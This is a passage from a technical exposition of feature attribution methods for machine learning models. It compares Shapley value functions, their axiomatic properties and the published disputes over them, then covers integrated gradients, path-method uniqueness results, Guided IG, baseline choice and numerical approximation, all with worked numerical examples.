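*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) compares value functions on two models that a moving company might use to recommend job applicants. The inputs are whether the applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. One model recommends all men, and the other recommends only men who lift well. In the data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. Both models output 1 for a man who lifts well. The table gives his scores for being male and for lifting well, in that order. The fixed-baseline row uses a woman who does not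 lift well as the baseline, and the other two rows are Merrick and Taly's results.

| Value function | Model that recommends all men | Model that requires both |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Background average | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| Conditioning | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.028, 0.472 |

With a background average, each input's score is the average of its fixed-baseline scores over all the background examples. For the model that requires both, a baseline from the 10% of women gives 0.5 to each input. A baseline from the 40% of men who lift poorly gives 1 to lifting, and a baseline identical to the applicant gives zero to both inputs. The weighted averages are 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting.

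Each value function preserves different properties of the network:

| Property of the network | Fixed baseline | Background average | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes, relative to the average prediction | Yes, relative to the average prediction |
| Linearity of the method | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symmetry | Yes | Only if the background treats both inputs alike | Only if the data treat both inputs alike |
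| Single-change sensitivity | Yes | Needs a single baseline | Needs a single baseline |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the fixed-baseline method is the only one that satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the scores unchanged. Demand monotonicity means that raising an input never lowers its score if the model's output never falls as that input rises. Their corollary for attribution omits completeness, which the underlying cost-sharing theorem includes. Completeness is needed because a rule that gives every input a score of zero would meet the other conditions.

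The background average can violate symmetry, as the second model in the hiring example shows. Swapping the model's two inputs doesn't change its output, and the applicant has a 1 for both, but the scores are 0.05 and 0.45 because being male is much more common in the data than being a good lifter. Sundararajan and Najmi count such cases as failures. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the unequal scores reasonable, because an input further from its mean moves the prediction further from the average.

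### Credit for an input the model never uses

Conditioning violates the dummy property even for a linear model. Let f = x₁, so the model ignores x₂. Suppose both inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The expected output is 0 with no inputs present and 1 whenever x₁ is present. If only x₂ is present, the expected value of x₁ is 0.8, so the expected output is also 0.8.

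If x₁ is added first, it gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. If x₂ is added first, it gets 0.8 and x₁ gets 0.2. Averaging the two orders gives scores of 0.6 for x₁ and 0.4 for x₂. A value function that uses a background average instead gives 1 and 0. Whether attribution methods agree on linear models thus depends on the value function, and they disagree when the inputs are correlated and the value function uses conditioning. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the same effect for normally distributed inputs, where correlation lets the values of other inputs change an input's score.

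Sundararajan and Najmi also say that conditioning violates linearity, but their example shows a violation of the dummy property instead. The models are y² and x, and both inputs are almost always small in the data. For the rare input (5, 5), y receives 22.5 from the first model, 0 from the second and 13.25 from their sum. The 22.5 and the 0 come from treating each model as a function of one input. If both models keep both inputs, conditioning gives y scores of 11.25 and 2, which sum to 13.25, so linearity holds. The score of 2 violates the dummy property because the second model does not use y.

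Conditioning requires examples that match the present inputs, which is difficult with continuous data because often no other example shares even one value with the input being explained. The only match is then that input itself, so whichever feature is added first receives the entire difference from the average, and all features get equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the ten features. Conditioning on the data still gave the other seven nonzero scores, and adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would have made all ten scores identical. Averaging over nearby examples reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how near an example must be.

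### Deletion in a linear filter

Some models can produce an output when inputs are missing, so they come with a value function of their own. In the two-signal example from the previous section, the Kalman filter forecasts 0 with no signals, 1.5 with only the signal of 3, 0 with only the signal of 0, and 1 with both. If these forecasts are the value function, the Shapley values are:

- signal of 3: (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25
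- signal of 0: (0 − 0.5)/2 = −0.25

Substituting a baseline of zero gave 1 and 0, which also sum to the forecast. The values 1.25 and −0.25 are the average revisions each signal caused across the two publication orders.

For this filter, deleting an input and conditioning on the remaining inputs give the same result. A neural network has no built-in way to handle missing inputs, but one can train a separate network for every subset of inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tried this with random forests, which combine many decision trees. The forests used ten yes-or-no questions about drug use to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained one forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of questions and computed each question's Shapley value from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional scores of a single forest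 trained on all ten questions.

### The dispute over the right value function

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditioning. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they suggested assuming that the inputs are independent, which amounts to using a background average. Janzing and colleagues argue that the supposed approximation is the correct definition. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers that a user enters into a program. The characteristics may influence each other, but the user can change any of the numbers without changing the rest. In the notation of causal inference,

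E[f | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, Z_rest)],

where "do" means setting the inputs in S rather than observing them. Observing x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁, which is where the score of 0.4 came from. Setting x₂ to 1 has no effect on x₁ or on the output.

Sundararajan and Najmi object to conditioning on similar grounds. If a rule forbids a model from using some feature, a large conditional score for that feature could mislead an auditor into thinking the model uses it. They prefer a fixed baseline, partly because users can choose one that suits their question. For a rejected loan applicant, a baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero, so the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

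Frye and colleagues defend conditioning. A background average combines values from different people or images, which can produce inputs that never occur. In the hiring data, one such input is a woman who lifts well. A network's outputs for these inputs may be arbitrary because the network never trained on them. Two networks that agree on all realistic inputs get the same scores under conditioning but can get different scores under a background average.

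Frye and colleagues showed this with a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then trained the network further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. The overall score for sex fell to zero with the background average, but the conditional scores of the two networks remained similar.

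Frye and colleagues also tested the value functions on artificial data with 20 features. The features normally rose and fell together, but in outliers the first five moved in the opposite direction. An outlier detector classified every example correctly. They counted an explanation as wrong if the five largest scores did not belong to those five features. A quarter of background-average explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Explanations based on conditioning were wrong far less often. However, this test favours a method that describes the data, because the standard is based on how the data were generated rather than on how the detector worked.

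Supporters of conditioning and supporters of the background average both appeal to fairness. In the model that recommends all men, conditioning gives lifting the same score as being male, which hides the fact that the model uses only sex. In the census experiment, the background average makes it seem that sex no longer matters, although the predictions have barely changed. When inputs are correlated, a single score cannot show both whether changing an input would change the output and whether that input carries information about the output.

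Neither approach models how one characteristic affects another in the real world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes including these effects. In the example with f = x₁, if the correlation of 0.8 arises entirely because x₂ influences x₁, changing x₂ would change x₁ and therefore the output, so the scores are again 0.6 and 0.4. If x₁ influences x₂ instead, the scores are 1 and 0. This approach requires a causal model of the inputs, which users often lack.

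Others have looked for compromises. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that the background average depends on unrealistic inputs and that conditioning depends too heavily on the data distribution. Their method evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) weakens the dummy property, requiring a zero score only when neither the model nor the probability density of the data depends on the input.

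The background average has become the usual choice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, use it by default. The same paper recommends conditioning for finding out which features carry information about a prediction. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated explanations for clarity and gave the highest ratings to a variant that draws each absent input separately, although it produces even more unrealistic combinations than the ordinary background average.

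### Additive models and interactions

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values with a background average recover additive models, as they do with a fixed baseline. The score of input i is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the background, even when the inputs are strongly correlated. With conditioning, the result requires independent inputs, since conditioning gave x₂ part of the output of f = x₁, which is additive.

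Bordt and von Luxburg checked the result on an additive model trained on US census data. The scores for one input lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for that input. If a model is additive, users can therefore see an input's nonlinear effect by plotting its scores against its values.

For a model with interactions, the formula divides each interaction equally among the inputs involved. A term that involves three inputs, for example, contributes a third of its dividend to each. This loses information in two ways:

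- Different models can have the same scores. The additive forecaster 0.7a + 0.5b gives 1.4 and 0.5 at the input (2, 1), exactly like N, and nothing in those numbers reveals that N has an interaction.
- Interactions can cancel. In the model ab − ac, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, a receives ½ from the first term and −½ from the second, for a total of zero. Yet a is part of both terms.

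Interaction indices avoid some of this loss by also scoring groups of inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg introduce n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n inputs and equal ordinary Shapley values when n = 1. For N, setting n = 2 gives 1.2 to a, 0.3 to b and 0.4 to the pair. Two other indices, Shapley Taylor and Faith-Shap, give the same result for N. With a background average, all three recover any model whose interactions involve at most n inputs.

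The indices can differ on larger interactions. One example is the product abc, with all inputs at 1, a baseline of 0, and scores only for single inputs and pairs. The n-Shapley values are ½ for each pair and −1/6 for each single input, while the Shapley Taylor index gives ⅓ to each pair and 0 to each single input. Both sets of scores sum to 1. Choosing how to share the three-way interaction among pairs raises the same difficulty as dividing N's 0.4 between a and b.

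Raising n until it covers every interaction removes the ambiguity for a given value function, but ten inputs already form 1,023 groups, and the scores become hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, whose output alternates between 0 and 1 across the cells of a grid. They could estimate an interaction of three inputs precisely, but with a reasonable number of samples they could only detect an interaction of seven, not measure it precisely. Small samples also produced false interactions among fewer inputs.

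### High scores for logically irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection, based on formal logic, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and from which no feature can be removed without losing that guarantee. They define a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one such set. They show that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and relevant ones can have a value of zero, sometimes for the same prediction.

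Shapley values can score an irrelevant input above a relevant one, as a model with two inputs shows. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 2 if x₂ = 1 and −2 if x₂ = 0. At the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ guarantees the output of 1 and fixing x₂ does not, so only x₁ is relevant. The average output is 0.5 with neither input fixed, 1 with x₁ fixed, 1.5 with x₂ fixed and 1 with both fixed. If x₁ is fixed first, its contribution is 0.5 and that of x₂ is 0. If x₂ is fixed first, its contribution is 1 and that of x₁ is −0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

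Similar failures occur for Boolean functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features from four up, there is a Boolean function for which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that, for any even number of features from four up, an irrelevant feature can have a positive or negative score while a relevant one scores zero.

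These results do not contradict Shapley's theorem. In the two-input example, x₂ is not a dummy, because it affects the output when x₁ = 0. The Shapley value includes the cases where x₁ = 0, whereas an abductive explanation holds x₁ at 1. The scores will mislead a reader who wants to know which features guaranteed the decision, but a reader who wants to know how the output departed from its average may find them reasonable.

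A follow-up paper, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), discusses possible replies. Defenders could say that other definitions of Shapley values exist, or that the counterexamples are small artificial classifiers rather than complex models used in practice. The second reply has limited force because one counterexample is enough to disprove a guarantee, but the counterexamples do not show how often trained networks have this problem. Defenders could also ask for the smallest abductive explanations instead of those from which no feature can be removed. According to the paper, this would make no difference for most of its examples, which have only one explanation.

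Later work keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes several alternatives that fix some or all of the failures, and a simple change to the SHAP software that fixes some of them. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) uses a value function based on whether the fixed features are sufficient for the prediction. If v(S) is 1 when they are and 0 otherwise, the example's scores become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

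The scores then always sum to 1 (unless the model's output never changes), so they no longer divide the difference between the prediction and its reference value. Such scores suit a classifier better than a forecaster. Neither observation alone guarantees the exact forecast of L or N, so a and b would each receive ½ under both models, whatever their coefficients.

### Computing the scores

Calculating Shapley values exactly with the formula requires evaluating the value function for every subset of the inputs. With d inputs and a fixed baseline, this takes 2^d network evaluations. Twenty inputs require about a million evaluations, and a background sample of 100 examples raises that to about 100 million. For a small image of 28 by 28 pixels, the number of subsets has 237 digits.

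Some models have a structure that makes Shapley values faster to compute. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that for linear regression and decision trees, the values can be computed in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, using either fixed baselines or background averages. Computing them for these models is NP-hard when the value function conditions on the distribution of a dataset, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. For several types of neural network, the calculation is hard even with a fixed baseline, the simplest value function.

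Most software therefore estimates the scores. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP uses the fact that Shapley values solve a weighted least-squares problem. Janzing and colleagues give the problem, which is to choose the scores φ that minimise

Σ k(S) · [v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φⱼ]²,

where the inner sum covers the inputs j in S. The weight is

k(S) = (n − 1)/[C(n, |S|)·|S|·(n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, so KernelSHAP imposes completeness as a constraint. It then fits the scores to a sample of the other subsets.

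As a result, a correct total is no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. For N, the least-squares problem has only two subsets besides the empty and full sets, {a} and {b}. Using both gives the correct scores, 1.4 for a and 0.5 for b. If the sample contains only {a}, the best fit sets a's score to 1.2, its value on its own, and the constraint assigns the remaining 0.7 to b. Both scores are off by 0.2, yet they still sum to 1.9. KernelSHAP would not need to sample with two inputs, but with hundreds it can evaluate only a tiny fraction of the subsets.

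Sampling random feature orders has the same weakness, because with a fixed baseline the contributions in every order sum to the correct total. Merrick and Taly instead calculate confidence intervals, which show how much the scores might change with another sample. Researchers have had few exact scores for realistic networks to test such estimates against. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP* that tests usually rely on very small networks or other kinds of models, and that estimates can be inaccurate when a model is highly nonlinear or has strong interactions.

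Their own algorithm computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each score. It uses techniques from neural network verification to bound how much an input can add to any subset in a group of subsets. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm splits the group according to whether some other input is present and computes the bounds again. In N, b adds 0.3 without a and 0.7 with a, so the tightest bounds before any split are 0.3 and 0.7. Splitting on a leaves one subset in each group and gives the exact score, 0.5.

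In L, b adds 0.3 whether or not a is present, so the bounds meet immediately. Boetius and colleagues prove that this happens for every linear model if the bounding method is exact for linear functions. The algorithm can also finish early on a network of piecewise-linear units if a few splits divide the problem into regions where the network is linear. It handles far more subsets than earlier exact methods, but its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

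## Gradients and integrated gradients

Shapley values require many evaluations of a network on altered inputs. Gradient methods instead use the network's partial derivatives. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes the derivatives for all inputs in one backward pass, so these methods need little computation even with thousands of inputs.

### Gradient saliency

Gradient saliency takes the partial derivatives at the input as the scores:

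Aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x

The idea comes from linear models, where analysts inspect the coefficients, and a derivative is the closest thing a network has to a coefficient. Gradient saliency has four of the six properties:

- Linearity of the method, because the derivative of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives.
- Implementation invariance, because derivatives depend only on the function. The chain rule gives the same answer however a program divides the calculation into steps.
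- The dummy property, because the derivative for an unused input is zero.
- Symmetry, because two interchangeable inputs with equal values have equal derivatives.

It lacks completeness and single-change sensitivity. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one input and one ReLU, a unit that outputs max(0, z) for an input z:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At the input x = 2, the derivative is 0, so x gets no credit for the change in output, even though it is the only input variable. Sarpong and Commey say that raw saliency has single-change sensitivity, but this counterexample disproves that.

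For the nonlinear forecaster N = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1·a²·b at (2, 1), the derivatives are

∂N/∂a = 0.6 + 0.2ab = 1.0

∂N/∂b = 0.3 + 0.1a² = 0.7

The derivatives describe small changes well. Raising a from 2 to 2.1 raises the forecast by 0.101, almost exactly 0.1 times the derivative. But they are rates per unit of input, so their sum, 1.7, need not match the forecast.

Gradient times input is another name for gradient times distance, usually with a baseline of zero. On N, it assigns a score of 2.0 to a and 0.7 to b. These scores are in the same unit as the forecast, but they sum to 2.7, while the forecast is 1.9.

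The interaction term causes the excess. Taking the derivative of a product with respect to one input, then multiplying by that input, gives the product multiplied by the number of times the input appears as a factor. In 0.1·a²·b, a appears twice and b once, so the scores count the term's value of 0.4 three times, as 0.8 for a and 0.4 for b. They count the linear terms once, which adds 1.5 and brings the total to 2.7. In general, gradient times input with a baseline of zero counts each term of a polynomial as many times as its degree.

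Gradient times input can also underestimate a feature's contribution. In the saturating example, it gives 0 × 2 = 0 instead of 1. The method is complete for linear models and for certain networks without constant terms, which the next section covers.

### Averaging the gradient along a line

Gradient saliency fails on the saturating example because it uses the gradient only at the input, where the output has already stopped changing. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

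Let g(t) = f(x′ + t·(x − x′)) be the model's output at a fraction t of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its rate of change is

g′(t) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t·(x − x′)).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating term by term gives

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt.

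Each term in this sum is the integrated gradient of one input, so the scores are complete by construction. Single-change sensitivity follows because unchanged inputs score zero. The other four properties carry over from the derivatives.

In the saturating example, the line passes through the points x = 2t. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full change in the output.

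For N with a baseline of (0, 0), the line passes through a = 2t and b = t, and the scores are

a: 2 · ∫₀¹ (0.6 + 0.4t²) dt = 2 · (0.6 + 0.4/3) = 1.467

b: 1 · ∫₀¹ (0.3 + 0.4t²) dt = 0.3 + 0.4/3 = 0.433

The integrated gradients attributions sum to 1.9. The linear terms contribute 1.2 to a and 0.3 to b, and the interaction contributes the remaining 0.4, of which a receives 0.267 and b receives 0.133, a 2:1 split. Gradient times input counted the interaction three times, twice for a and once for b. Averaging t² along the line divides those amounts by three and leaves their ratio unchanged. The Shapley value splits the 0.4 equally.

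Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the general rule that integrated gradients divides a product of powers among its inputs in proportion to their exponents, provided each input is measured as a distance from the baseline. In their example, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂ with both distances equal to 2, integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of the output to x₁, and the Shapley value attributes half. They call the proportional split equitable and the equal split naive.

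That judgement depends on how each input is recorded. Suppose the forecaster stores c = a² instead of a. The same forecast is then written as 0.6√c + 0.3b + 0.1cb, where c and b have the same power in the interaction. Integrated gradients now gives 1.4 to c and 0.5 to b, which are the Shapley values. The Shapley values do not change, because the four outputs they use are the same. Switching from prices to their logarithms can therefore change the integrated gradients without changing any forecast.

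Integrated gradients and the Shapley value also differ when one input limits the output. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0), x₁ is the smaller number at every point after the baseline on the straight line to the input. Integrated gradients therefore attributes the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value attributes ½ to each input.

Sundararajan and colleagues also used the method to find a fault in a network that predicts whether a molecule acts on a given biological target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms, because the architecture did not fully combine atom features with atom-pair features. In a related network, completeness let them express the scores as shares of a prediction. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the output and unbonded pairs contributed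 −3%.

### Aumann–Shapley pricing

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley pricing rule from economics. A supplier meets demands q₁, …, qₙ at a total cost of C(q). The rule sets the price of one unit of product i to its average marginal cost as all production expands from zero in fixed proportions:

pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂qᵢ(t·q) dt

The charges pᵢ·qᵢ cover the total cost exactly, for the same reason that integrated gradients is complete.

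Suppose two customers order 1 and 3 units of the same good, and the cost is the cube of total output, or 64. The marginal cost of a unit never depends on who ordered it, so under integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, both customers pay 16 per unit, for charges of 16 and 48. The Shapley value instead averages each customer's added cost over the two sequences in which the supplier could serve them. This gives charges of 19 and 45, so the small customer pays 19 per unit and the large one 15. Equal unit prices seem fair for identical goods, but it is less clear that two inputs of a network deserve equal scores per unit merely because the network adds them together.

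### What the uniqueness theorems assume

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the input. A path method picks a route γ(t) and gives input i the score

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

Every path method is complete, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A walk is a path that changes the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in a fixed order. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is the average of the attributions over all walks.

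In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims about uniqueness:

- Path methods are the only attribution methods that have implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and the dummy property.
- Integrated gradients is the only path method that has symmetry.

They acknowledged that other methods, including the Shapley value, also have all six properties if averaging over several paths is allowed. Both claims turned out to need further conditions.

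The claim about path methods relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman proved in 2004 for cost sharing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) found that the theorem does not apply directly to neural networks. Friedman considered only smooth cost functions that never fall as demand rises, rules that never charge a negative amount, and monotone paths, on which no input moves away from its final value. The 2017 paper applied his conclusion without these restrictions.

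Their counterexample uses the model x₁x₂, the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). The path runs from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0). The output stays at 0 on the first segment, rises by 1 as x₁ increases, and falls by 1 as x₂ returns to zero, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores −1. This method has all four properties in the claim, but no average of monotone paths could produce these scores, because a monotone path never gives a negative score when the model's output never falls as its inputs rise.

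As an input moves along a straight line, a hidden unit's activation can rise and then fall. Researchers who use integrated gradients to score hidden units therefore integrate along a path that can reverse direction.

Lundstrom and colleagues correct the claim with a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls when any input moves from its baseline value towards its actual value. For smooth models, a method satisfies this condition together with completeness, linearity and the dummy property exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max units wherever the scores exist and the function's kinks take up zero length on almost every path. It is still unknown whether every method with the four original properties is an average of path methods if the paths may reverse direction.

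Lerma and Lucas identified a different gap in the claim about symmetry in 2021. Symmetry restricts a path only when two interchangeable inputs have the same value and the same baseline. A path method can follow the straight line in those cases, bend everywhere else, and still satisfy symmetry. For example, symmetry does not restrict the path at the input (2, 1).

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which covers changes to an input's zero point as well as its units. Any input and baseline that differ in every coordinate can be shifted and rescaled to (1, …, 1) and (0, …, 0), so the path between them must be a shifted and rescaled copy of one basic path between those two points. All inputs on the basic path have the same baseline and the same final value, so by symmetry the path must be straight.

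They prove four characterisations in total. The table lists what each assumes and which assumption excludes the Shapley value.

| Characterisation | Assumptions | What excludes the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| By symmetry | A single monotone path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | The restriction to a single path |
| By proportionality | Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | Proportionality |
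| By symmetric monotonicity | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
| By products of powers | The rule for dividing products of powers, continuity of Taylor approximations | The rule for dividing products |

When a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its value, as in the pricing example. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this requirement seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models.

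Symmetric monotonicity compares scores per unit of distance from the baseline. If one more unit of xᵢ adds no more to model f than one more unit of xⱼ adds to model g, everywhere between the baseline and the input, then xᵢ's score per unit in f must not exceed xⱼ's in g. A feature that equals its baseline value must score zero. The Shapley value violates symmetric monotonicity in the pricing example, where both customers always have the same marginal cost but pay 19 and 15 per unit. The economist Peyton Young used the same principle to characterise Aumann–Shapley pricing in 1985.

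The characterisation by symmetric monotonicity covers smooth models. For ReLU networks, it also requires either non-decreasing positivity or a version of symmetric monotonicity that compares small finite changes instead of derivatives. The characterisation by products of powers covers only analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near each point. Its continuity condition requires the scores for a model's Taylor polynomials to approach the scores for the model itself.

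Sarpong and Commey write that each characterisation fixes the path in advance, but only the symmetry characterisation assumes a path. The other three derive it, but each includes an assumption that rules out the 1:1 split of N's interaction, and a user who finds that split reasonable has no reason to accept the assumption. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that any single attribution method is best, and they treat the distinguishing assumptions as a guide to when integrated gradients is suitable.

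### Paths that depend on the model

On images, integrated gradients often gives large scores to scattered pixels that have nothing to do with the predicted object. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace part of this noise to the straight path from the baseline to the image. Along much of this path the output barely changes, but the gradient remains large and points in directions unrelated to the path. The resulting contributions cancel when summed over all pixels but remain in the individual pixel scores.

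Guided IG chooses its path step by step. At each step, it considers the inputs that have not yet reached their final values and moves only those with the smallest absolute derivatives (the lowest 10% in the original experiments) towards those values. On N, the derivatives at (0, 0) are 0.6 for a and 0.3 for b, so b moves first. The derivative for b stays smaller until b reaches 1, and then a moves. The scores are 1.6 for a and 0.3 for b, so a receives the whole interaction.

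Guided IG keeps completeness, single-change sensitivity, the dummy property, symmetry and implementation invariance. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity for further study, but a small example shows that the method violates linearity. The model 0.5b alone gives scores of 0 for a and 0.5 for b, so if we add it to N, linearity requires scores of 1.6 and 0.8. But the extra term raises the derivative for b at the start to 0.8, so a moves first, and Guided IG returns 1.2 for both inputs. The score for a therefore falls by 0.4, even though the added term does not contain a. Under integrated gradients, the score for a is 1.467 with or without the extra term.

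Guided IG also loses affine scale invariance. Recording a in units one tenth the size changes its value to 20 and its starting derivative to 0.06. Then a moves first, and the scores for N change from 1.6 and 0.3 to 1.2 and 0.7.

| Property | Gradient saliency | Gradient times distance | Integrated gradients | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity of the method | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
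| Dummy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single-change sensitivity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affine scale invariance | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the methods on closed loops that run from an image through two random points and back to the image. They argue that each pixel's scores around a loop should sum to zero, because each path has a reverse that undoes it. Over 10,000 loops, the mean squared error of integrated gradients was about four to five times that of Guided IG, depending on the network. Such errors can come from interactions between inputs as well as from noise. On N, the exact integrated gradients around the loop from (0, 0) to (2, 0) to (2, 1) and back sum to −0.267 for a and 0.267 for b, entirely because of the interaction.

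They also measured how well the scores picked out the objects that people had marked in images. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, integrated gradients reached 0.655 and Guided IG 0.712. On retinal scans for diabetic eye disease, Guided IG reached only 0.619, below both integrated gradients (0.833) and a simple edge detector (0.643). Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised its result to 0.863. Agreement with human markings is weak evidence that the scores reflect what a network uses, since the network may be using the background.

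*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) uses the model to determine the baseline as well as the path. It repeatedly alters the input so that its representation in the network's second-to-last layer moves closer to that of an example from another class. The altered inputs form the path, and the last one is the baseline. Two networks that compute the same function can differ in that layer and so produce different paths and scores, which means IG² can violate implementation invariance. Guided IG keeps this property because it uses only derivatives of the output.

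### Choosing and averaging baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, so that the attribution scores approximately add up to the prediction. They add that the baseline should also contain no signal of its own. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the network's output for "elephant" is zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attribution scores for a photograph of an elephant would partly reflect the microscope.

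A black image and random noise both meet this requirement, although black may show edges more clearly. For text, a vector of zeros replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. No real word has this embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero.

The baseline affects both the total attribution and how an interaction is split between inputs. With a baseline of (1, 0) for N, the line follows a = 1 + t and b = t. The scores are 0.767 for a and 0.533 for b, which sum to the difference between 1.9 and the baseline forecast of 0.6. Of the 0.4 from the interaction term, a receives 0.167 and b receives 0.233. The larger share now goes to b instead of a because a is already partly present at the baseline.

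According to Zhuo and Ge, there is no consensus on the best baseline. Researchers use white, blurred and random images as well as black ones. In tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, replacing a black baseline with the average over two random ones raised the agreement of integrated gradients with human markings from 0.655 to 0.689 on ImageNet, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.791 on the retinal scans.

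Expected gradients avoids relying on a single baseline by averaging integrated gradients over a distribution of them. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, write it as

Aᵢ = E[(xᵢ − zᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(t·x + (1 − t)·z)],

where z is a random baseline and t is a random number between 0 and 1. Software can estimate the average by drawing a new z and t each time, without computing a full integral for each baseline. If (0, 0) and (1, 0) are equally likely baselines for N, the scores are 1.117 and 0.483. They sum to 1.6, which is the forecast of 1.9 minus the average baseline forecast of 0.3.

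Linearity, implementation invariance, the dummy property and affine scale invariance apply unchanged to expected gradients. Lundstrom and colleagues reformulate the other axioms. Symmetry, for example, now requires that swapping the two inputs leave the distribution of baselines unchanged. For single-change sensitivity, the baselines may vary only in one input, and the average baseline prediction must differ from the prediction being explained.

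### Numerical error

Software usually approximates the integral by averaging the derivatives at m points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues place the points at the end of each step, at t = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. With one step, the only point is the input itself, and the result is gradient times distance. The table shows how the scores for N approach the exact values.

| Steps | Score of a | Score of b | Sum | Gap from 1.9 |
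|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.700 | 2.700 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 1.508 | 0.454 | 1.962 | 0.062 |
| 100 | 1.471 | 0.435 | 1.906 | 0.006 |

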